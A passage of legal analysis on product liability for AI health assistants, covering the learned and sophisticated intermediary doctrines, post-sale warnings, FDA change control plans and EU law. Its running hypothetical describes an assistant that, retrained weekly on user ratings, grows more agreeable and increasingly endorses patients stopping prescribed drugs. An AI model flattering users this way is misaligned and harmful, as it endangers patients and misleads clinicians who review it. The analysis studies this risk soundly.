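Courts have refused to apply the doctrine when nobody was weighing the risks for the individual patient. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (Merrill, 1968), Glynn Davis contracted polio after taking a polio vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic. The Ninth Circuit held that the manufacturer had to warn the people receiving the vaccine because the clinic had no doctor to assess each of them.

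A second exception concerns advertising to patients. Norplant was a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of a woman's arm. Women who sued its maker, Wyeth, alleged that it had advertised Norplant on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* without mentioning that removal could be painful and leave scars. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*, O'Hern (1999) wrote for New Jersey's highest court that the law rested on "images of health care that no longer exist". The court held that a maker that promotes a prescription drug directly to patients can owe them a warning too, but it presumed that a maker that followed federal rules on advertising and labelling had met this duty.

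West Virginia went further and declined to adopt the doctrine at all in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl* (Chief Justice Davis, 2007). Nancy Gellner had died suddenly on the third day after she began taking Propulsid, a drug that her doctor had prescribed and partly supplied from the manufacturer's free samples. The court considered the doctrine outdated because health care had changed and drug makers now marketed to the public, according to InsureReinsure's *West Virginia Rejects the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2007). The Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule* objects that direct advertising was not at issue in the case.

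In a concurring opinion, Maynard (2007) raised a concern about fairness by imagining a patient who sues both a small-town doctor and the maker of a heavily advertised drug. Under the doctrine, the doctor would stay in the lawsuit and the manufacturer would drop out. The same concern applies to AI, because a clinic that bought the health assistant could find itself in the doctor's place.

West Virginia's legislature reversed the ruling in 2016, and WLF's *West Virginia Legislatively Recognizes the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) counts the state as the 38th to adopt the doctrine. The statute, West Virginia Legislature's *Adequate pharmaceutical warnings*, requires claimants to prove that the maker unreasonably failed to warn health-care providers who could have reduced the risk. Unlike section 6(d), it has no exception for patients whom no provider can protect. If the health assistant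 counted as a medical device there, a patient who used it without a provider might have no warning claim. But the legislature wrote that it meant to "allow the development of" the doctrine, which gives courts some room to add the exception.

### A clinician using the assistant

These cases involved drugs, vaccines and implants, and the rule does not clearly cover the health assistant. The Third Restatement defines a prescription device as one that sellers can legally supply only by prescription, whereas the developer offers the assistant to anyone. A court would have to extend the doctrine by analogy to apply it to the assistant.

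Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, distinguish AI that advises patients directly from AI that advises a clinician, such as a tool in a patient's electronic record that warns the doctor about drug interactions. They think the doctrine may still protect the developer in the second case, because the doctor exercises her own judgement before any advice reaches the patient. They add that federal guidance, including the guidance on planned changes to medical AI, assumes that a clinician supervises the AI in this way.

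The first premise is that the clinician understands the risk. She knows what can happen when a patient stops taking a blood thinner, but not how often the assistant endorses stopping or which patients' messages prompt it to. Suppose she has 20 medication conversations a day with the assistant, 250 days a year. She would see it endorse stopping a drug about once a year at the release rate, and about four times a year at the rate reached after eight updates. During the eight weeks of updates, she would have only 800 conversations, far too few to notice the change.

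*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that the doctrine gets the balance of knowledge backwards, because a busy clinician is less able than the developer to detect when a model has given a fluent answer with invented evidence. This is fair as a description of what she knows about the assistant, but it doesn't settle the matter, because she doesn't need to understand a model to reject its bad advice about a medicine she knows well. The doctrine's second premise is that she will reject such advice.

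### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

The experiments only partly support that premise. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using and criticising AI, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

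The comparison group had good advice rather than none, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of that advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) made the more useful comparison for a court. When the AI was wrong, clinicians diagnosed 63% of cases correctly on their own and 53% when they saw its prediction. When the system withheld low-confidence predictions, accuracy was 62%, but missed diagnoses became more common.

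In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI system's answers with sources and let them change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians abandoned their correct answer 35.4% of the time.

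Their resistance depended on whether the sources looked convincing. Physicians resisted the wrong answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought no source supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the convincing sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, a developer should not assume that adding citations makes a clinician's review safer.

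Experience helps reviewers resist wrong suggestions, though not enough to make review reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

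Other trials are more favourable to the doctrine. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists adopted the AI's mistake in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, though that total includes readings in which the AI made no mistake. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of the model's responses, and the cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified such errors.

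Suppose a clinician reviews every answer from the health assistant and rejects 64.6% of the bad ones, the rate in Chanda and colleagues' study. Monthly injuries after eight updates would fall from 8 to about 2.8, which is still more than the release version would have caused with no review. If the bad answers came with convincing citations and clinicians rejected only 8 in 23, there would be about 5.2 injuries a month.

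Clinicians might do better than this with a familiar drug, or worse because the assistant's mistakes are so rare. Half of the cases in the Pakistani trial had a planted error, whereas the assistant endorses stopping a drug once in 1,250 conversations, so a clinician who is used to sensible answers has little reason to scrutinise the next one.

The third premise, that the clinician knows the patient, fits better. She can examine the patient and read the record, and she may know why a colleague prescribed the drug. But if the assistant keeps a memory of the patient's earlier conversations, it may be responding to something the clinician has never seen.

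A clinic can also give patients the assistant to use at home. The developer might then argue that it had warned the clinic, but no clinician would read the answer before the patient did. This is more like the mass immunisation clinic in Montana than a doctor's appointment, and a court should treat it that way unless the clinic actually reviews the answers.

### A patient using the assistant alone

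The case for the doctrine is much weaker when a patient consults the assistant without a clinician. She knows her own symptoms and wishes, but she may not know that stopping the drug is dangerous, and she probably doesn't know how her symptoms and wishes affect that risk. She is asking the assistant because she can't easily judge this herself. Etkin and Joralemon conclude that the basis for protecting the developer "falls away", so the developer owes its duty directly to the patient. They consider it unsettled whether her claim would be in strict liability, negligence or something else.

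Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users, or roughly 7% of everyone surveyed, had changed their medication because of it. They also cite an experiment in which lay people could not reliably distinguish inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers and trusted both about equally.

The doctor who prescribed the drug is the intermediary for its manufacturer, though the developer might point out that she presumably told the patient not to stop suddenly. The developer has told the doctor nothing about the assistant, and she may not know that her patient uses it. In a survey of nearly 1,700 American physicians cited by Etkin and Joralemon, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI.

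The developer can also warn the patient directly on the screen, whereas drug makers could not easily warn patients directly when the doctrine began. Lutes and Hughes write in *When the Front Door Is an Algorithm* that OpenAI's health product explicitly stops short of making diagnoses. A statement like that may lower patients' expectations. But if a patient agrees to a general warning in January and the assistant tells her in March that stopping her medicine is reasonable, the answer will probably influence her more than the warning. A warning beside that answer would be more useful, although a system that can recognise when to show it could usually give a better answer instead.

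Etkin and Joralemon's main conclusion concerns doctors rather than developers. They argue that ordinary malpractice law may come to require clinicians to ask whether patients have had advice from a chatbot. Clinicians in accredited organisations already have to ask what medicines a patient is taking, but that question can miss a drug she has stopped or is thinking of stopping. Etkin and Joralemon recommend adding one intake question that asks whether the patient has used an AI chatbot for advice about medications or symptoms.

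The question takes little time to ask and could prevent some injuries, but it can't help a patient who stops taking a blood thinner and has a stroke before her next appointment. Failing to ask it should not make a doctor an intermediary for a product she never chose.

### A warning that goes out of date

Unlike a pill, which stays the same even if its maker learns more about it after selling it, the health assistant changes every week. Suppose the developer told clinics at release that the assistant endorses stopping a prescribed drug in about 2 of every 10,000 medication conversations. After eight updates, that warning would be wrong by a factor of four, and a clinician who relied on it would be less informed than the doctrine assumes. A vaguer warning that "AI can make mistakes" would stay true through any number of updates, but it would never help her judge when to be more careful.

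The clinician also cannot see what other users have taught the system, because only the developer has their ratings. *Beyond Automation* describes the doctrine as a useful analogy that fits less well when an individual clinician cannot realistically check the system's behaviour, and learning after release is a clear example.

Clinicians' ratings may also help train the assistant, whereas a doctor who prescribes a drug does not change its chemistry. If clinicians rate confident answers with several citations higher, training will produce more of them. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that clinicians are worst at rejecting wrong answers of this kind. Training on clinicians' approval could therefore weaken the review that the developer relies on in its defence. No experiment described here has tested this, but a developer that trains on clinicians' ratings has good reason to check for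 it.

A clinician who rates answers can't tell from her own rating how many other people gave the same one or how the developer used it. She may therefore not understand the risk, though a developer might argue that she does because she is taking part in training.

### What an update notice would have to contain

To rely on the doctrine after the eighth update, the developer would need to tell clinicians, in terms they could use, what had changed. The following table shows what such a notice would contain, assuming that the developer has tested 100,000 medication conversations and that all the added endorsements go to the 10% of patients who complain of side effects.

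| The clinician needs to know | Entry for the eighth update |
|---|---|
| Which version is running | Eighth update, with the date and time it went live at the clinic |
| What behaviour changed | The assistant more often endorses stopping a prescribed drug |
| How much it changed | 8 in 10,000 medication conversations, against 6.7 a week earlier and 2 at release |
| How sure the developer is | 80 endorsements in 100,000 test conversations, so the true rate is probably between 6.3 and 10 in 10,000 |
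| Who is most at risk | Patients who complain of side effects, at about 62 in 10,000 |
| Where the change came from | Training on ratings from patients and clinicians, if tests support that explanation |
| What to do now | Check any answer about stopping a drug, and contact the patients on an attached list |
| How to avoid the update | Return to the release version, or switch off answers about stopping drugs |

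Comparison with the release version is as essential in warnings as in testing, because a clinician could reasonably ignore eight separate notices that each report a small weekly increase.

The attached list may be more useful than the percentages. A clinic with 10,000 medication conversations a month would have about eight patients to contact, and its staff could phone them in an afternoon. Drug makers rarely know which patients have had a dangerous reaction, but the developer can search its own logs for dangerous answers if privacy rules and its contract with the clinic allow it.

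If the developer sent notices every week, people would stop reading them. The developer could instead send one whenever the rate passed a fixed limit. With a limit of 3 in 10,000, the third update would trigger the first notice. The clinic should receive the notice before the update goes live, or clinicians will be using a version that nobody has warned them about.

How the notice reaches the clinician probably matters too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with two cues. One cue gave the model's accuracy on a benchmark. The other rated each recommendation with a number and a coloured traffic light, based on the judgements of three other models. Three of the six cases contained planted errors. Physicians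 who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the two cues together, so it does not establish which one helped. Neither cue was a notice about an update. Still, the results make a warning next to the answer look more promising than an email to the clinic's administrator.

A patient who proves that the notice was inadequate must also show that a better one would have protected her. In *Perez*, the trial court had dismissed the women's claims partly because they had not shown that a different warning would have changed their doctors' decisions. A clinician might honestly testify that she would have treated a rate of 8 in 10,000 the same way as 2 in 10,000, since both sound tiny. The patient's argument is much stronger if the missing notice would have put her name on a list of people to call.

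Under the Third Restatement, even a good warning does not replace a safer design that the developer could reasonably have adopted. If a developer measures a fourfold rise in dangerous advice, describes it accurately in the warning and releases the update anyway, the patient has strong evidence for her design claim.

### Business deployers outside medicine

Outside medicine, a developer would have to use a related defence, the sophisticated intermediary rule. The Supreme Court of California adopted it in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), a case about asbestos. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled cement pipe made by Johns-Manville and developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Special Electric had arranged the sale of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville. It argued that it had no duty to warn a company that already knew so much about asbestos.

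The court required a supplier using this defence to prove two things. First, it must have warned the buyer, or known that the buyer was aware or should have been aware of the specific danger. Second, it must have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would encounter the product. Whether its reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have warned users itself.

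Special Electric did not establish the defence. Johns-Manville knew about asbestos in general, but no evidence showed that it knew of crocidolite's particular danger. At least one Special Electric salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other types. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

Suppose an appliance retailer uses a customer support chatbot that its developer retrains weekly on customer ratings. Customers like being told that they can fix things themselves, and after several updates the chatbot starts agreeing that they can bypass a heater's safety switch. The retailer knows that chatbots make mistakes, much as Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but it cannot know that the latest update made this mistake more common unless the developer tells it. Under *Webb*, the retailer's general sophistication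 should not be enough to relieve the developer of its duty to warn.

The developer would have a better defence if it did what a ski-binding maker did in *Persons v. Salomon North America* (1990), an earlier California case that the court discussed. The maker's bindings did not release properly with certain untreated plastic boots. It had no practical way to warn each skier, but it told the rental shop about the problem and explained how to recognise and treat those boots. A developer could similarly tell the retailer which questions produce the dangerous answer and how to block it.

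The last of the three factors usually favours the injured customer. A developer that runs the chatbot can put a warning on the customer's screen, whereas a company that ships asbestos in bulk cannot easily print one on someone else's pipe. In her partial dissent in *Webb*, Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye suggested that information technology might now let even raw material suppliers reach the people at risk. She also thought that a supplier should have to warn the buyer or know that the buyer is actually aware of the danger. That is the better rule for a system that changes weekly, because what a buyer "should" know can be out of date within days.

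Some developers supply only the model, and the retailer builds everything the customer sees. It is then harder for the developer to warn customers directly, and it could more reasonably rely on the retailer to do so, especially if their contract required the retailer to pass on safety notices. But the retailer may prefer not to tell customers that its assistant has become less safe, and under *Webb* that kind of commercial motive is a reason for the supplier to be cautious.

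The rule could therefore cover businesses outside medicine, but it offers developers less certainty than the learned intermediary doctrine because a jury usually decides whether reliance was reasonable. The court also left open how the rule applies to a buyer's own employees, such as maintenance staff who follow advice from a chatbot their employer bought.

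## Judging what the developer did after release

American product law usually judges a product as it was when it was sold. Sidley, a law firm, points out that this works better for goods that stay the same than for AI that changes as people use it. If a court treats the health assistant as a single product distributed at launch, the patient may have to base a claim on what the developer did in the weeks after launch.

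### The duties to warn and to recall

Section 10 of the Third Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have given a warning, even if the product was sound when sold. Most states now accept some version of this duty. Bexis (2024), who writes from the defence side, cites decisions rejecting it under Illinois, Mississippi and Oklahoma law.

In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire predicted that the state would accept the duty. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell off the back of a golf car. The manufacturer, Textron, had last sold the car in 2001, and its only warning about riding on the back was on the dashboard. In 2003, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general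 counsel asked for more details but apparently told nobody else in the company. The court allowed the claim to go to trial.

A developer that runs the system on its own computers meets Section 10's four requirements more easily than a seller of golf cars does.

| Requirement | Textron's golf car | The health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk | An accident database and the 2003 letter | Conversation logs, complaints and the developer's own tests |
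| It can identify the users, who are probably unaware of the risk | Textron knew which dealer owned the car | Patients and clinics have accounts, and cannot see what an update changed |
| A warning can reach them in time to help | A new decal on each car | A message on the screen |
| The risk justifies the burden | Many cars to find and relabel | Almost no cost per message |

Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016) gives the usual objection to the duty: manufacturers struggle to trace products that change hands. This objection has little force against a developer whose users log in. According to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, New Jersey's statute covers dangers that a manufacturer discovers after the product "leaves its control", but the health assistant never leaves its developer's control.

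American courts are much less willing to require a recall. Section 11 makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the seller acts carelessly after the government orders a recall or after starting one voluntarily. Bexis cites courts across the country that follow this approach. These courts reason that finding and replacing goods is very expensive, that a duty to recall would penalise companies for improving later models, and that regulators are better placed to decide.

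The first reason hardly applies to a rollback, which took OpenAI about a day. The developer could still cite section 11, so the patient should avoid describing her claim as a failure to recall. She isn't asking the developer to retrieve anything. Each new conversation supplies the assistant again, and a manufacturer that keeps shipping a product it knows to be dangerous is responsible for the new shipments. If the developer does begin a rollback, section 11 requires it to take reasonable care. Restoring the release version for patients at home while leaving the eighth update running in clinics would probably not meet that standard.

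According to Medmarc's *Post-Sale Duties*, a seller is still liable for a product that was defective when sold, even if it issues a warning later.

### A procedure for judging conduct over time

A court can reconstruct the developer's conduct by asking five questions:

1. What did the developer monitor, and could that have revealed the problem?
2. When did the first sign of the problem appear?
3. Who saw it, and whom did they tell?
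4. How long did the correction take after that?
5. Did the developer tell the people who had already received the bad advice?

Ratings would not reveal this problem, and comparing each version only with the previous one would probably miss it. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system for medical AI that compares every retrained model with a fixed reference. In a sepsis-prediction demonstration, one retrained model detected 70.2% of cases. That was above the hard minimum of 66% but 2.1 percentage points below the original model, so the system sent the retrained model for clinical review. The researchers created the problem themselves and chose illustrative thresholds, so the demonstration shows that the decision rules work but does not measure how often they would catch a real decline.

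The timeline below applies the five questions to the health assistant, again assuming that all the added endorsements go to the 10% of patients who complain of side effects.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Endorsements per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Release. The developer tracks ratings and reads 1,000 random medication conversations a week | 2.0 |
| 22 June (week 3) | The third update goes live. Ratings are up, and the samples have shown nothing | 3.4 |
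| 2 July (week 4) | A clinic pharmacist reports that the assistant endorsed stopping a blood thinner. Support staff close the complaint | 4.0 |
| 10 July (week 5) | After two more reports, an engineer runs 5,000 test conversations about side effects on each version. The live version endorses stopping a drug 15 times and the release version once. She recommends a rollback | 4.8 |
| 13 July (week 6) | Managers release the sixth update as planned | 5.7 |
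| 31 July (week 8) | Managers cancel the ninth update but leave the eighth running | 8.0 |
| 7 August (week 9) | The developer restores the release version | 8.0, then 2.0 |
| 21 August (week 11) | The developer emails the clinics. It never contacts patients | 2.0 |

Suppose three patients who complained of side effects each stopped a blood thinner on the assistant's advice and had a stroke within days. The added endorsements are concentrated among patients like them, so the probability that the updates caused the advice is 87% in week 3, 95% in week 6 and 97% in week 9. The cases differ in what the developer knew.

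**The patient injured on 24 June, in week 3**, has the weakest claim about conduct after release. Nobody at the developer knew of the problem, so she must show that somebody should have. The first three weekly samples would together contain no endorsements about 49% of the time, so finding none was weak evidence that the model had no problem. The engineer's test, run on the third update, would have produced about 8 endorsements on average, compared with 1 for the release version. A jury could find that a developer training on patients' ratings should have run such a test from the start, but it could also reasonably excuse a developer that had not yet received a complaint.

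The patient injured on 15 July, in week 6, has a strong claim. The developer had the test results five days earlier and could have completed a rollback before she asked her question, but it released another update instead. If the results had arrived on 14 July, the developer could say it needed a little time to check them, and the argument would shift to the pharmacist's report of 2 July. Support staff had closed that complaint, much as Textron's lawyer apparently did not share the 2003 letter. Under section 10, it is enough that the seller should have known of the danger.

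**The patient injured on 5 August, in week 9,** has the strongest claim. The managers took the problem seriously enough to cancel the ninth update, but that did not protect people using the eighth. Afdideh and colleagues' system decides whether to release a new model separately from whether the live one is safe, a distinction the managers missed. Between 10 July and 7 August, the assistant endorsed stopping a drug about 450 more times than the release version would have, which means four or five additional injuries, costing roughly $900,000.

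The fifth question matters most when harm takes time to appear. By 10 July, the updated versions had endorsed stopping a drug in about 370 conversations, which on the case's figures would lead to three or four injuries. The developer could have messaged every patient involved at almost no cost. If the patient from week 3 had had her stroke on 20 July instead, she could argue that the developer had ten days to tell her to call her doctor. Her claim would then be stronger than that of her neighbour, who received the same advice on the same day but had a stroke that week.

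### When every update is a repair

The patient from week 6 wants to tell the jury that the developer rolled the assistant back about three weeks after her injury. Federal Rule of Evidence 407, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, mostly prevents this. If a later measure would have made the injury less likely had it been taken earlier, she cannot use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. She may use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the developer disputes that.

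*Understanding Evidence*, a textbook, gives two reasons for the rule. Courts do not want to discourage people from making things safer, and a repair is weak evidence of earlier fault because careful people make repairs too.

The rule works well when an owner mends a staircase once. But when a developer retrains its system every week, the same change can come before one patient's injury and after another's. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014) explains that a 1997 clarification of the federal rule limits the exclusion to measures taken after the event that caused the injury. The patient from week 9 can therefore tell the jury that managers cancelled an update on 31 July, but the developer could try to keep the same fact out of the week 6 patient's trial.

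The rule does not cover updates that made the assistant worse, because they would not have made the injury less likely. A routine update that happens to reduce the danger is a harder case. Read literally, the rule excludes evidence of it, because the rule covers any measure that would have made the injury less likely, whatever the defendant's reason for taking it. But the developer would have released its weekly update whether or not anyone had been hurt, so admitting the evidence would not discourage such updates. Courts disagree about whether the rule covers safety changes that defendants made without knowing of the plaintiff's injury. For weekly updates, it seems better to admit the evidence, since the literal reading would let a developer keep much of its version history from the jury.

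A rollback raises less difficulty than a new fix because the release version existed before anyone was injured. The patient's expert can present that version as the safer alternative without mentioning that the developer went back to it. The engineer's test should also be admissible, because federal courts have generally distinguished investigations from repairs.

State rules vary. California's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's equivalent does not apply to strict liability claims, which could matter in the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Under *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*, a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect is admissible to prove the defect, so a frank update notice to a Texas clinic could become evidence against the developer. The developer should still send it, because silence after 10 July would look much worse.

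### The FDA's change control plans

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has also traditionally assumed that products stay the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for changes that need review. In 2022 Congress authorised an exception called the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes its intended changes in advance. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

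The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. These recommendations are not binding. In the December 2024 version, the FDA wrote that the guidance covered both updates that people review and updates that software makes automatically, which it called "continuous learning". The agency can require a manufacturer to give notice if a device does not work as intended under its plan.

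According to Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, the FDA expects these plans to cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Healthcare Dive reports that the changes must also stay within the device's intended use. A plan to retrain weekly on whatever patients rate highly would probably be too open-ended. A plan with a fixed test would be more promising. For example, the developer could promise to block any update that endorsed stopping a drug more than three times in 5,000 test conversations about side effects. That rule would block the third update about 95% of the time, and would wrongly block an update as safe as the release version about 2% of the time.

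Few AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%), so the two teams evidently counted differently.

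The FDA's list held 1,614 authorisations for AI medical devices in October 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Nobody appears to have published a count of those that keep learning from patients on their own, but the number is probably close to zero. Afdideh and colleagues write that manufacturers generally lock their AI devices after authorisation, so the model stays fixed until the manufacturer makes a controlled change. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one such change to Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a lung disease. The plan required the retrained version to meet the same accuracy targets as the original.

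The Congressional Research Service found no sign, as of June 2026, that the FDA had authorised any device based on generative AI. Some software that advises clinicians falls outside the agency's authority if they can independently review the basis for its advice, but that exclusion does not apply to advice given directly to patients. Even if the FDA did regulate the health assistant, the agency's database of adverse events might not show the problem. Afdideh and colleagues note that a gradual decline in performance is not itself a reportable event. A clinic might report one patient's stroke, but no single report would show that the dangerous advice had become four times as common.

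### When federal approval blocks a claim

FDA approval can protect a manufacturer from lawsuits, but only if the device went through the right kind of review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with premarket approval, the agency's strictest review, burst during a procedure on a patient's coronary artery. The Supreme Court held that this approval imposed federal requirements on the device, and that the patient could not use state law to impose different or additional ones. A state claim can still proceed if it is based on a breach of the federal requirements.

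Most AI medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that this process did not block similar state claims. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found that, of 950 AI devices authorised by June 2024, 924 had 510(k) clearance and only 4 had premarket approval. *Riegel* therefore currently protects very few AI developers.

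If the health assistant did receive premarket approval, with a plan that allowed at most 3 endorsements in 10,000 conversations, the developer's defence would depend on which version a patient sued over. She could not argue that the limit should have been 2, but she could probably sue over the third update, because its rate of 3.4 exceeded the plan's limit.

Sundholm, in *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech*, doubts that such plans can work for the most powerful adaptive systems. He expects a developer's description of future changes to be vague or unreliable because nobody fully understands these systems' calculations. He proposes that the FDA instead approve the processes that developers and health-care providers will follow when using the system. Developers would not be guaranteed protection under *Riegel* after that kind of review, so patients could still sue. Sundholm would make the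 developer, the health system and the physician jointly liable as participants in a common enterprise, so that a patient could recover damages without proving which of them had caused the failure.

His criticism of the plans seems too strong. A limit on dangerous answers is specific and testable even if the model's weights are unreadable. Joint liability would help a patient when the records are missing or the cause is obscure, but the timeline shows that the cause is sometimes clear. By week 9, the developer's managers had known about the problem for almost four weeks, and the clinics had not received a notice. Making a physician liable for that delay would compensate the patient without putting pressure on the people who could have ended it, unless the physician could recover the money from the developer.

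### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act includes a rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. The rule seems to fit the health assistant, since its agreeable answers attract the ratings that train the next version. If "bias" did not include excessive agreement, as a developer might argue, the rule would leave out one of the best-documented feedback loops in AI.

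Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to follow a written monitoring plan for collecting and analysing information about performance throughout the system's life. A developer that recorded only ratings would struggle to comply.

The Act has its own version of the change control plan. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale. Changes the developer planned and documented at the first assessment are exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this documentation must be, so developers cannot be sure that a plan for weekly retraining would qualify.

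None of these duties will apply to medical devices until August 2028, because a law adopted in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements for such devices (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*). The Commission may also limit some of these duties where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, and it must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

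A separate proposal from December 2025 would add change control plans to the EU's medical device law. Freyer and colleagues welcome this but note that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate, not open-ended learning. At present, the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell a fixed model instead. A fixed model would have spared the patients in the timeline, but it would also deprive others of any safety improvements from updates.

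Regulators enforce the AI Act, and a breach does not by itself entitle an injured patient to compensation. She would seek it under the EU's product liability rules, which take account of a manufacturer's continuing control over a product after sale.

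## Applying the European Union's product liability rules

An injured patient in the European Union can seek compensation under Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The directive replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm that defective products cause. It has one test for every kind of defect, so the patient would not have to classify the defect as one of manufacturing or design.

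The directive covers only products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have excluded products released on 9 December, the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which would therefore apply to a health assistant released on 1 June 2026. Suppose instead that the developer launched it in the EU on 1 June 2027, and that everything else in the timeline also happened a year later.

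### Whether the assistant is a product

Article 4 defines software as a product. Recital 13, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, lists AI systems as a type of software and treats software as a product whether people install it, reach it over a network or subscribe to it as a service. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, though recitals are not binding. European courts should therefore be able to settle quickly whether an app is a product or a service, a question disputed in the United States.

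The dispute over ideas and information remains, because Recital 13 also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from what counts as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, and the health assistant's developer would cite that ruling.

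Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, gives the developer some support. He considers a user with a fever who asks a chatbot for medical advice, and calls the case contentious because the directive excludes information. He also thinks AI systems will generally fall under the directive as parts of a device or machine. That view is hard to reconcile with recital 13, which recognises standalone software and says it can cause damage when it runs. The assistant also differs from the newspaper, which printed the same sentence for everyone, because it composes each answer by running software that the developer has trained. The better reading is that the directive covers the assistant, but the exclusion for information is probably the developer's best argument.

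### Who counts as the manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under their own name or trademark. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative, so someone in Lyon might not have to sue in California.

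A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. If they don't, the change must meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
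- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or raises the level of risk.

The telehealth company's fine-tuning raised the number of endorsements from 20 to 500 in 1,000 runs. If the company fine-tuned the model without the developer's consent, it is the manufacturer of what it sells. It could escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that it did not affect. Someone who rebuilds a washing machine without changing the motor could use this defence if the motor is faulty, but the company may find it harder to use because fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model.

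### What she can recover

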